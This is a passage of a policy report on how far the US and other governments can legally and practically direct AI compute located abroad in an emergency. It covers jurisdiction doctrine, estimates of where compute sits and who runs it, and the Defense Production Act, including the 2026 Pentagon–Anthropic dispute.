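# How far governments can reach AI compute in other countries, and whether allies could pool it in a crisis

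## What it means for a government to reach compute abroad

AI compute is the capacity of specialized chips in data centers to train and run AI models. A government that counts on commercial compute in an emergency may find that some of it is in other countries, under other laws, and that foreign companies run some of the compute at home. Reaching compute abroad means getting machines in other countries to do a chosen job, on a government's order, soon enough to be useful.

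On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. Skinner (2026) reported the warning in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, and added that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. In a plausible emergency, such attacks get much worse, and hospitals and ports in several allied countries stop working in the same week. The defenders would want AI models to read through software, find the flaws and write the repairs. Every running copy of such a model occupies chips, so checking a lot of software quickly would take many chips, which commercial clouds have. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 had already set the goal, as Defense One (2025) reported, to "codify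 priority access to computing resources" for the Defense Department in a national emergency.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that the United States could assert some legal claim over 76% of the world's compute, counting both what is located in the country and what US companies operate elsewhere. This figure measures nominal compute, which is all the compute credited to a country by location or by the nationality of its owners or operators. The defenders need to know the reachable compute, which is the part that an order could put to a chosen use within a stated time.

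A government may have a claim to far more compute abroad than it could use in an emergency. Chips in a data center usually have users already. According to the *2025 AI Action Plan*, a company that wants large-scale compute must often sign a long-term contract with a hyperscaler, one of the handful of largest cloud and data-center companies, so much of even a friendly company's capacity may already be committed to other customers when an emergency begins. Nominal totals also overlap. A US company's data center in Ireland counts toward the American total by nationality and toward the Irish total by location, so adding the two totals counts the same chips twice. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a claim turns into control only with enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments involved.

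### One data center and its parties

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a US cloud company runs a data center in Dublin with 10,000 AI chips. It rents the building from a property fund and owns the chips through an Irish subsidiary. A German carmaker has a three-year contract to use 8,000 of the chips, and the cloud company uses the other 2,000 for its own services.

| Party | In the Dublin case | Its hold on the chips |
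|---|---|---|
| Owner | The property fund (building) and the Irish subsidiary (chips) | Can sell or lease what it owns, but may have no means of running anything on it |
| Operator | The US cloud company | Assigns, starts and stops work on the machines |
| Tenant | The German carmaker | Chooses what runs on its 8,000 chips while the contract lasts |
| Home state | The United States, where the operator has its headquarters | Can give orders to the parent company |
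| Host state | Ireland, where the data center stands | Can give orders to everyone on the site, and can send the police |

Germany has no row of its own because it is neither home nor host, but if German law allowed it, the government could order the carmaker to give up its computing time for the emergency. That would free four-fifths of the site, more than the US government could get from the operator's own 2,000 chips, and the operator would not have to break a contract.

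Real arrangements are often more complicated. In *Investigative Jurisdiction*, a study of how police obtain data from other countries, Shurson (2025) describes "CloudMail", an imaginary American email company with an Irish subsidiary and servers in Iceland and Britain. A British suspect's emails could be in any of the four countries or in transit between them. Shurson therefore considers the location of data a poor guide to which state should have a say over it. Location favors the host country more with compute, because a company can keep copies of an email anywhere, while a chip sits in one building, draws on one country's power grid, and cannot do a customer's work while it does the government's.

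### The grounds for a claim

Under international law, a state needs a link to a matter in order to regulate it. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes the general test as a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it wants to regulate. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) lists five more specific grounds in customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Two of these, the nationality of a victim and the universal concern over certain crimes, have little bearing on data centers. The other three are territory, nationality and the protection of the state's own security.

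In the Dublin case, Ireland has the clearest territorial claim because the building, the chips and the staff are all there. The United States has a weaker one, based on the authority states also claim over acts that begin on their soil and finish elsewhere. That arguably covers an engineer in Seattle who starts a job on a Dublin machine.

The stronger American claim rests on nationality. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so Richardson and colleagues describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks" into data centers on foreign soil. The United States and China already use this power over data, with laws that make their companies hand it over wherever they store it. The Irish subsidiary is a little harder to reach this way, because a company registered in Ireland is generally an Irish national legally. The safer course for Washington is to order the American parent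 to instruct the subsidiary, but this works only if the subsidiary's directors do as the parent tells them.

Security is probably the weakest of the three bases for an emergency order. The American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, since succeeded by a fourth edition, limited this ground to certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against the security of the state" or a few similar interests. That covers the hackers, but not a data center that has attacked nobody and merely owns useful chips. Van Benthem and colleagues think a range of cyber activities could engage a state's "vital interests", so a government might try to stretch the principle. It would hardly need to if the attackers were renting chips in Dublin, but the order would then be to remove them from the machines, not to take the machines over.

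### Making a rule and enforcing it

A good claim entitles a state to make a rule. Ryngaert separates this power, the jurisdiction to prescribe, from the jurisdiction to enforce, which is the power to compel people to comply. The power of courts to hear cases is a third category. Most of what follows about compute abroad depends on the distinction between prescribing and enforcing, and the classic authority for it is a case about a shipping accident.

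In its 1927 *Lotus* judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not use its power "in any form" on another state's soil unless some rule permits it. But it found no such general ban on a state applying its law, in its own courts, to things that happened elsewhere. The case began in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France protested that only French courts could try him. The Court found no rule against the trial, since the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. The police, however, could arrest the officer only because he had come ashore. The Court added that it would have been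 unlawful for a warship to send someone aboard a foreign vessel at sea to investigate.

States have since narrowed the freedom the judgment gave them to regulate conduct abroad. Van Benthem and colleagues conclude from later practice that a state now needs a recognized basis before it regulates what foreigners do outside its territory. The judgment's limit on enforcement still stands, so a state needs another state's consent to enforce its laws on that state's territory.

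In the Dublin example, the United States can make a rule requiring the cloud company to free its 2,000 chips, and can fine the parent company in an American court if it refuses. It can reach the company's headquarters, as the officer could be reached once he came ashore, but it cannot send marshals to the data center, which is outside its territory.

An American court might never reach the question of the fine. As Ryngaert explains, US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Much therefore depends on the wording of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other business. If the law clearly applies abroad, international law would give the company little help. When a court cannot read a federal statute consistently with international law, the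 statute prevails inside the United States, though the US may then be answerable to Ireland for the breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state that gives a company at home an order about machines abroad is making a rule or enforcing one. One view is that the order is only a demand, and the state enforces nothing until it punishes a refusal. Shurson takes what she calls the dominant view, that an order backed by penalties is already an exercise of compulsory power. States issue such orders for data regardless. Belgian courts, for instance, have told a US provider to hand over data or pay. Shurson would accept the practice within limits, including that it should cover only digital evidence and should not violate the other state's sovereignty.

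An order for compute demands much more than an order for data. Police can copy an email without removing it from the mailbox, but if a government takes 2,000 chips in Ireland for a month, somebody else loses the use of them for that month, and Ireland supplies the electricity. The growing acceptance of cross-border data orders is therefore rather weak support for cross-border compute orders, even where the same company would receive both.

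A government also could not avoid the problem by logging in to the machines itself. A teaching module on cybercrime from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, treats unauthorized access to systems in another country, without the host country's knowledge and permission, as a possible violation of sovereignty, even when the purpose is to stop a cyberattack. This objection would not apply if Ireland gave permission.

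### Direction and denial

So far the government has wanted to use the Dublin chips. This is direction, which means making compute run a chosen task. Denial means cutting off someone's access to compute, chips or software without gaining the use of them. Denial is much easier than direction, and it is often what people have in mind when they speak of a government's power over foreign compute.

Denying compute and directing it require people to act in different places. The United States can deny compute by refusing an export license for the next shipment of chips, or by forbidding an American company to serve a particular customer. The people who must obey are mostly in the United States, and they mostly have to refrain from doing something. To direct compute, the United States needs someone to move the existing work off the chips, load the new model, and keep the site powered, connected and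 staffed for as long as the job lasts. If the site is in Ireland, much of that work happens there, and an Irish court can stop it.

A government may thus be able to cut off a data center's supply of chips without being able to direct how the data center is used. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which they had information on the chips, which gives American export controls a very wide reach. But they also found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no American or Chinese operator that they could identify. If a local company runs such a site on American chips, the US government can block further deliveries, but it has no one there whom it can order to run anything. Blocking deliveries also takes time to have an effect, because the chips already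 installed keep working.

Host states, too, can be able to shut down a site without being able to use it. Ireland could cut off the Dublin site's electricity in an afternoon, but to run a flaw-finding model there it would need the operator's passwords, software and engineers, some of whom may be in Seattle.

In the cyber crisis, denial is useful mainly against attackers who rent their compute. It doesn't give defenders any more compute, so an estimate of emergency capacity that counts it will be too high.

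### Four steps from an order to a working machine

For an order to yield any compute abroad, four things have to be true.

1. The government has legal authority to give the order. An emergency statute that stops at the border fails at once.
2. The company is able to comply. It must have technical control of the chips and some way of moving the tenants off them.
3. The host state does not stop it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests.
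4. The site still works. In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, and no order from Washington could have put those machines to work while they were down.

A site that fails one step contributes nothing, however well it does on the other three, so the losses multiply:

reachable compute = nominal compute × *a* × *c* × *h* × *s*

Here *a* is the share of the nominal total that the government has authority over, *c* the share of that which companies can hand over, *h* the share of what remains that host states let through, and *s* the share of that at sites in working order. To illustrate with invented figures, 41% of the nominal total would be left if every share were 80%, and 13% if every share were 60%. Each share has to be a share of what the previous step left, because the failures tend to happen together. For example, a host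 state under attack may claim the chips in the same week that it loses the building they are in. All four shares also depend on the deadline. A company that cannot move its existing customers off the chips in a day may manage it in a month, but a month also gives the host state time to object.

The host's consent removes the third obstacle, and it may also make the American statute unnecessary. Ireland has its own authority over the site, so if Irish law provides for it, the Irish government can give the order itself, and the gaps in the American statute no longer matter. A US government that wants those 2,000 chips quickly may do best to start by asking the Irish government.

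## Where AI compute sits, who owns it and who runs it

The hypothetical data center in Dublin is in Ireland but has an American operator. Its chips can be counted as Irish or American, because an Irish subsidiary of an American company owns them. The same difficulty arises in counting a whole country's compute. One can count the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies operate, and countries rank differently on each count.

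A country's companies can be active in more parts of the AI supply chain than are present on its territory, or in fewer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 parts and looks at which countries have a place in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are active in nine parts, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one part, while four parts are present in Vietnam.

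### Compute by location

Most AI compute is in the United States. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in a list of known AI chip clusters kept by Epoch AI, a research group, and China had 15%. Epoch has since tried a second method, which traces chips through customs records and Chinese production data. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% in China.

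The estimates of 15% and 10% for China come from methods that miss different things, so the difference doesn't show that its share fell. A list of clusters depends on someone disclosing them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese numbers in the cluster data as lower bounds because they included only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing. Customs records include shipments that nobody announced, but traders can falsify the records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The American share hardly changes between the two methods, so it is probably about right.

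According to the customs figures, about 18% of the world's AI compute is in countries other than the United States and China. That is the most the US government could hope to reach abroad, since it can hardly expect to direct machines in China.

A chip's users may also be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely through cloud services. If a bank in Frankfurt runs its models in Iowa, for example, the compute it uses counts toward the American total.

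### Compute by owner

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing output of one Nvidia H100 chip. This implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

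The 5% estimate of China's share is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to between 8% and 10%. The 5% also excludes any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

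The Chinese share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at about 11% when compute is measured by electrical power. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so this measure overstates how much work they can do. H100-equivalents are more useful to an emergency planner, who needs to know how much work the machines can do, but they reflect peak speed, and a chip's real output depends on the job.

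Epoch AI uses the word "owner" loosely. Outside investors may have a stake in a data center that it assigns to a technology company, and it counts chips that an AI developer rents as the cloud company's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both companies rented nearly all of them. Together they were using roughly 15% of the world's stock. A government that ordered a cloud company to free up chips might well find that OpenAI or Anthropic was using them.

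Owners and operators can also be different companies. Microsoft rents chips from smaller, specialized cloud companies and rents them out to others, so it operates some compute it doesn't own. Meta owns a great deal of compute but has no cloud business. It uses much of that compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

### Why the totals cannot be subtracted

The five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute and the United States contains 72%, but the difference between these figures can't be used to work out how much compute American companies own abroad. The 71% excludes every other American owner, including SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, while the 72% includes foreign-owned chips on American soil. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has announced a 300-megawatt data center in New Jersey, for example. The two percentages also come from separate datasets covering different periods.

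Almost any amount of American-owned compute abroad would be consistent with these totals. The five hyperscalers could keep all their chips at home, in which case others would own nearly all of the 18% in third countries. They could also own that entire 18% and have only 53% of the world's compute at home, with other owners making up the rest of the American total. Epoch AI does not estimate the actual split. As of early 2026, it considered location outside the scope of its ownership data, and noted only that building data centers in other countries is "fairly common" for the American hyperscalers.

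The uncertainty is 18% of 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 million, which is more than the combined fleets of OpenAI and Anthropic. Narrowing it requires data on individual sites.

### Who operates the sites outside the United States

The most useful data on individual sites comes from Richardson and colleagues, whose estimate of America's nominal compute appeared in the previous section. They tried to find out who operates data centers in the rest of the world. In mid-2024, for each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the answer was unclear, they searched by hand. They reviewed every entry themselves and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

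The team looked for an operator for each project, meaning a company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects had a published chip count, so the team used reported investment as a stand-in for compute.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
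| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because their sites tend to be large. Their share is even higher among projects that reportedly involve AI. American operators had the only identified investment in 26 countries, and Chinese operators had the only identified investment in eight. Both had identified investment in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

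The biggest weakness in the table is its last row, the AI sites whose operators are unidentified. American companies' share of AI investment is 56% if they run none of these sites and 81% if they run all of them. Where Richardson and colleagues could identify an operator, American companies accounted for about three-quarters of the investment. The same might be true of the rest, although famous companies are easier to identify than obscure local ones.

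Other problems are harder to quantify. Money is an imperfect proxy for chips, since land, labor and shipping cost more in some countries than in others. The search question may have favored projects that governments had promoted as national assets over ordinary commercial ones. The definition of an operator is broad. The list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines, and such a company may be unable to run anything on the chips in its building. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects were public.

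Richardson and colleagues calculated their 76% from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research company, that the United States has 54% of the world's capacity. They added 48% of the remaining 46% to that 54%. For AI data centers, they used 56% instead of 48%, which gave 80%. But Synergy's figure covers all hyperscale data centers, which do much besides AI.

Epoch's customs data is a better starting point for AI. If 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China, and American companies operate 56% of that, then they operate about 10% of the world's AI compute there. Adding the 72% located in the United States brings the nominal American total to 82%, or about 87% if every unidentified operator were American. These figures are rough because they combine investment data from 2024 with customs data from 2026, but they do show that the United States has roughly seven times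 as much AI compute at home as its companies operate abroad.

### Cloud regions by country and by company

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, University of Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) split a country's control over compute into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips inside them.

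They then counted the cloud regions of nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together account for about 70% of the world market. A cloud region is a cluster of large, connected data centers that a customer can choose from a menu. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that they found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips that could train models and nine had only chips suited to running finished ones.

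The European Union had 27 AI regions, the United States 26 and China 22. But American companies ran 87 AI regions in total, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

| Way of counting | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute on its territory | 72% | about 10% | about 5% |
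| AI compute its companies own | more than 71% | 5%, or 8–10% with smuggled chips | no separate estimate |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips that its companies run | 87 | 39 | 6 |

We can infer that at least 61 of the American companies' 87 regions are outside the United States, that at least 17 of the Chinese companies' regions are outside China, and that foreign companies run at least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union.

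The census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, so these numbers don't measure capacity. The EU's first place is an artifact of this counting method. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from the hyperscalers, for an earlier version of the census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). None could or would say how many chips any region had, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the same method, lists the lack of quantities as its main limitation. The census also leaves out private clusters, such as those of Meta and SpaceX, and small local clouds.

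It is still good evidence about who runs the public cloud in a given country, and on that question it matches the investment data. According to ITPro, the researchers conclude that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both AI data centers on their territory and domestic companies running them. The third level of sovereignty, which concerns who supplies the chips, matters for denying others compute rather than directing how it is used. The United States is far ahead at this level because Nvidia supplies most of the chips in these regions.

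### Ireland, the Nordic countries, Britain and the Gulf

Announcements are much easier to find than working capacity, and some published rankings mix the two. A ranking on the data graphics site Voronoi (2025) puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, though the whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. It also lists only about 188,000 chips for the country, so each would have to match more than 120 H100s. The UAE figure seems to come from sites that hadn't been built. Epoch AI's 2025 cluster list gives 20 million H100-equivalents to a campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030, and another 2.5 million to one phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project on the same campus. Epoch labels both as planned and describes the figures as very rough guesses based on the expected power supply.

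Europe 2031 includes a database of Europe's known AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts and projects that their total capacity will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of that year. At the world's average ratio of power to computing, 2 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, so the rest of Europe, including Ireland, Britain, France and Germany, probably has less than 1 gigawatt.

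| | Public cloud regions, October 2023 | AI capacity in operation, 2026 | Announced or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 4, of which 1 had AI chips | Most of Europe's 2 GW | Norway: about 1.9 GW by 2031 |
| Ireland | 3, of which 2 had AI chips | A share of the rest of Europe's total, under 1 GW | No separate forecast |
| Britain | 6, of which 2 had AI chips | A share of the rest of Europe's total, under 1 GW | At least one site above 500 MW by 2031 |
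| Gulf states | 8, of which 1 had AI chips | No firm figure | UAE: 5 GW; Saudi Arabia: 3.5 GW |

The first column comes from the earlier Oxford census, which is old and covers only six providers and the main Nvidia chips, not Google's own. The Nordic row shows how misleading a count of cloud regions can be. The census found these chips in only one Nordic region, in Sweden, yet the Nordics now have most of Europe's AI compute. Some of that compute is newer than the census, and some probably belongs to companies the census didn't cover.

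Ireland may have more AI compute than its row suggests. Europe 2031 tracks sites that companies describe as AI data centers. It leaves out general-purpose hyperscale data centers, which may also contain AI chips, and Ireland has many of them. Europe 2031 expects the omission to be small for the continent as a whole, but it could matter a good deal for a country as small as Ireland.

The Gulf's plans are much larger. Besides the Abu Dhabi campus, Epoch's 2025 list includes a 1.5-gigawatt site at Neom in Saudi Arabia, with a first phase of 300 megawatts due in 2028, and up to 500 megawatts for Humain, a Saudi AI company. Humain's first phase was to be 18,000 Nvidia chips, a large order but a tiny part of the announced total. All of these were plans when Epoch listed them, and it is uncertain how much has since gone into service. Wartime damage has also reduced the region's existing cloud capacity.

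Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied, and for 27% of those in Ireland. A government planning for an emergency should therefore count only compute that is already running.

### Compute abroad, or foreign operators at home

American companies run many AI sites abroad, but this is only a mild problem for the United States because 72% of the world's AI compute is on American soil. The foreign sites become important if the machines at home are full or damaged, or if a job has to run close to its users. China has the same kind of problem on a smaller scale. Chinese cloud companies run at least 17 AI regions outside China, and there is also an unknown amount of rented compute.

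Most European countries host AI compute run by foreign companies. In an emergency, Ireland would deal mostly with the local subsidiaries of American companies, and Britain is in much the same position. France and Germany are a little better off because they have their own cloud companies, OVHcloud and Hetzner, though the three European providers in the Oxford census ran a total of only six AI regions. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, so a large emergency job might not fit there, and the obvious place to look for more would be the United States.

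The Gulf states are heading for a mix of local and American operators. G42, an Emirati company, is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and run it with American companies, so the Emirati and American governments will each have a company they can give orders to. In India, Taiwan and South Korea, many large projects have no known American or Chinese operator. The site and the operator may therefore both fall under the host government's law, which would make it simpler for that government to give orders.

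The Oxford census found no AI regions in about 160 countries. Some have small local clouds or a university supercomputer, but nearly all depend on machines abroad, owned by foreign companies, for serious AI work. Their governments have no claim to those machines based on either territory or the owner's nationality. In an emergency, they could rely only on their contracts as customers and on whatever compute their allies had agreed to lend.

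## What a US emergency order can compel

Most of the compute that a US emergency order could reach is in the United States, and the main law for reaching it is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the Act, which gives government orders priority, gives the president strong power over domestic data centers. Under the current rules, Title I probably doesn't compel anything abroad, and the government tells companies that it doesn't.

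To see how the Act works within the US, suppose the cloud company in the Dublin example has a second site in Virginia, also with 10,000 chips, and a carmaker rents 8,000 of them. In the cyber crisis, the US government wants as much of the Virginia site as it can get for a month to look for flaws in hospital software.

### From a finding to a rated order

The president can give priority to contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". National defense here covers far more than weapons. *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course from the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure among national defense programs. The bureau is the Commerce Department agency that runs the system for industrial goods and services. Before anyone uses the power, a cabinet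 secretary must determine in writing that a program qualifies. For the hospitals, that would be the secretary of homeland security.

The Act also sets a stricter test for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot get what it needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute's wording requires it only for control of general distribution. Rationing AI chips across the economy would need such a finding, while an order to one cloud company for a month of computing probably would not.

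An authorized agency can then place a rated order, which is an ordinary purchase order with a priority rating, a delivery date ("immediately" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. Most rated orders carry the lower rating, DO, which puts them ahead of all unrated business. A DX order also goes ahead of DO orders, but only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can currently approve one. The Defense Department places about 400,000 rated contracts a year, so military work with the same rating could already be in the queue when a DO order for hospital software arrives.

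### What the company must do

A company in the United States must accept a rated order for anything it normally supplies, and charge no more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It usually has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, which would be too slow in a cyber crisis. But in an emergency, the order can require an answer within six hours, or within twelve if the hazard is still imminent.

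The company may not refuse an order on the grounds that it has other customers. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it does not supply.

Another exception, which could matter a good deal for AI, lets a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. Meta, which has no cloud business, might be able to refuse. A company that has sold some must accept orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in those two years. In Virginia, the cloud company would arguably have to accept orders for up to the 8,000 chips' worth of compute that the carmaker rents, but could keep the 2,000 chips it has always used itself.

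After accepting the order, the company must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. It has to displace the carmaker's work only if it cannot serve both customers in time. If it has idle chips in Ohio that would do the job, it can use those and leave the carmaker's work where it is.

The company must also put the same rating on its orders to American suppliers for whatever it needs to do the work, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. Small purchases are exempt if the goods will arrive on time without a rating. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government can require the company to do the job but cannot use a rated order to compel its engineers to work.

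### Allocation, penalties and protection from lawsuits

If rated orders are not enough, the government can allocate materials, services and facilities directly, though it has never tried this with compute. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, to take or stop an action, or to limit how much it devotes to a given use. For example, the government could order every large cloud company to reserve a tenth of its chips. Allocation may also work better than rated orders for reaching Meta's chips, because the own-use exception is part of the rules on rated orders.

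A willful violation carries criminal penalties of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If each chip rents for an assumed $2 an hour, a month's use of the carmaker's 8,000 chips is worth about $11.5 million, so the fine alone would be unlikely to deter a company. The prospect of prison might, and the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

The Act's protection from lawsuits probably does more to secure cooperation. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying, so the carmaker could not sue the cloud company for damages over the month it lost. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late because Vietnam War orders came first, even where officials had asked for priority informally.

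The government cannot use the Act to take over the building. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining power lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders, but it has to pay for them.

### Whether renting out compute is a covered service

Renting out chips by the hour, as cloud companies do, almost certainly counts as a service under the Defense Production Act. The Act defines services broadly, to include efforts needed for national defense programs and activities, and the Commerce Department's authority covers all materials, services and facilities that the president has not assigned to another department. Commerce's regulation excludes certain communications services, which a separate executive order governs. An operator might claim that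 exclusion for its network links, but the claim would be much weaker for its chips.

No court has ruled on the point, and the government's 2025 plan to secure priority access through agreements with cloud companies suggests that officials did not want to rely on the Act alone.

### Whether Title I is in force

As of December 5, 2026, Title I is in force but expires on December 11, while Section 707 does not expire. A clause in a stopgap spending law that took effect in early September moved Title I's expiry date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026).

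Another short extension of the Act seems likely. Congress passed the last two in the annual defense bill of December 2025 and in September's stopgap law. It now needs to pass new versions of both, and Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* on December 3 that the Senate majority leader had taken a procedural step toward combining them. But Congress has let the Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

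The first of those lapses covered the whole of the Gulf War, so the government fell back on older laws. One of them, the Military Selective Service Act, lets the president give priority to orders for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose operator refuses to fill them. It would be a poor substitute in the cyber crisis because it covers "articles or materials" for military use, while the hospitals need a service for civilians.

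A bill in the House would extend the Act to 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. This limit would hardly matter in a crisis serious enough for the government to commandeer cloud time, because the president could declare an emergency the same day.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

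In February 2026 the Defense Department came close to using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's military contract ruled out using the models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a memorandum directing that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 26 statement reported by TechInformed that the department had threatened to invoke the Act to force their removal.

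Anthropic already sold to the government, so the harder question was whether the threat could make it drop its restrictions. The company could have argued that the restrictions were among its regular terms of sale, which a buyer must meet even when placing a rated order. If the department wanted a model retrained without safeguards, Anthropic could also have argued that it sold no such product, since the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that it cannot compel them to produce something they do not supply. But the Bureau's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*, a set of answers to companies' questions, leaves open whether an older version of a material is the same item as the changed version a supplier now sells. It would be similarly unclear whether a model without its safeguards is the same item as the model with them.

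The government's best reply would have been that the Act is broader than the regulation. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and he might claim that these include the conditions of use.

The government never put these arguments to a court, because it dropped the threat. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In this report's terms, the government switched from direction to a kind of exclusion. It stopped buying from the company and tried to make its contractors do the same.

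The lawsuits that followed were about the exclusion. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures in March, and in late August she ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported. She also noted that the designation contradicted the earlier threat, which had treated Anthropic as essential to national defense. According to MeriTalk, Lin pointed out that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on the company only days before he called it a risk.

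But the Pentagon had also acted under a second procurement law, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to that action separately. A divided panel upheld the designation on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider.

The dispute barely changes the law on compelling AI companies, but it suggests that an order for chips alone would be easier to defend than an order for a model. The carmaker's chips in Virginia work the same way for any user, but the flaw-finding model that the government wants to run on them may come with terms set by its developer. The government could therefore secure the chips and still have to argue over the model.

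### The presumption that US laws stop at the border

The Defense Production Act requires any "person" capable of filling an order to accept it. Its definition of a person includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and state and local governments, and does not specify nationality or location. Read literally, the definition would cover an Irish company in Dublin.

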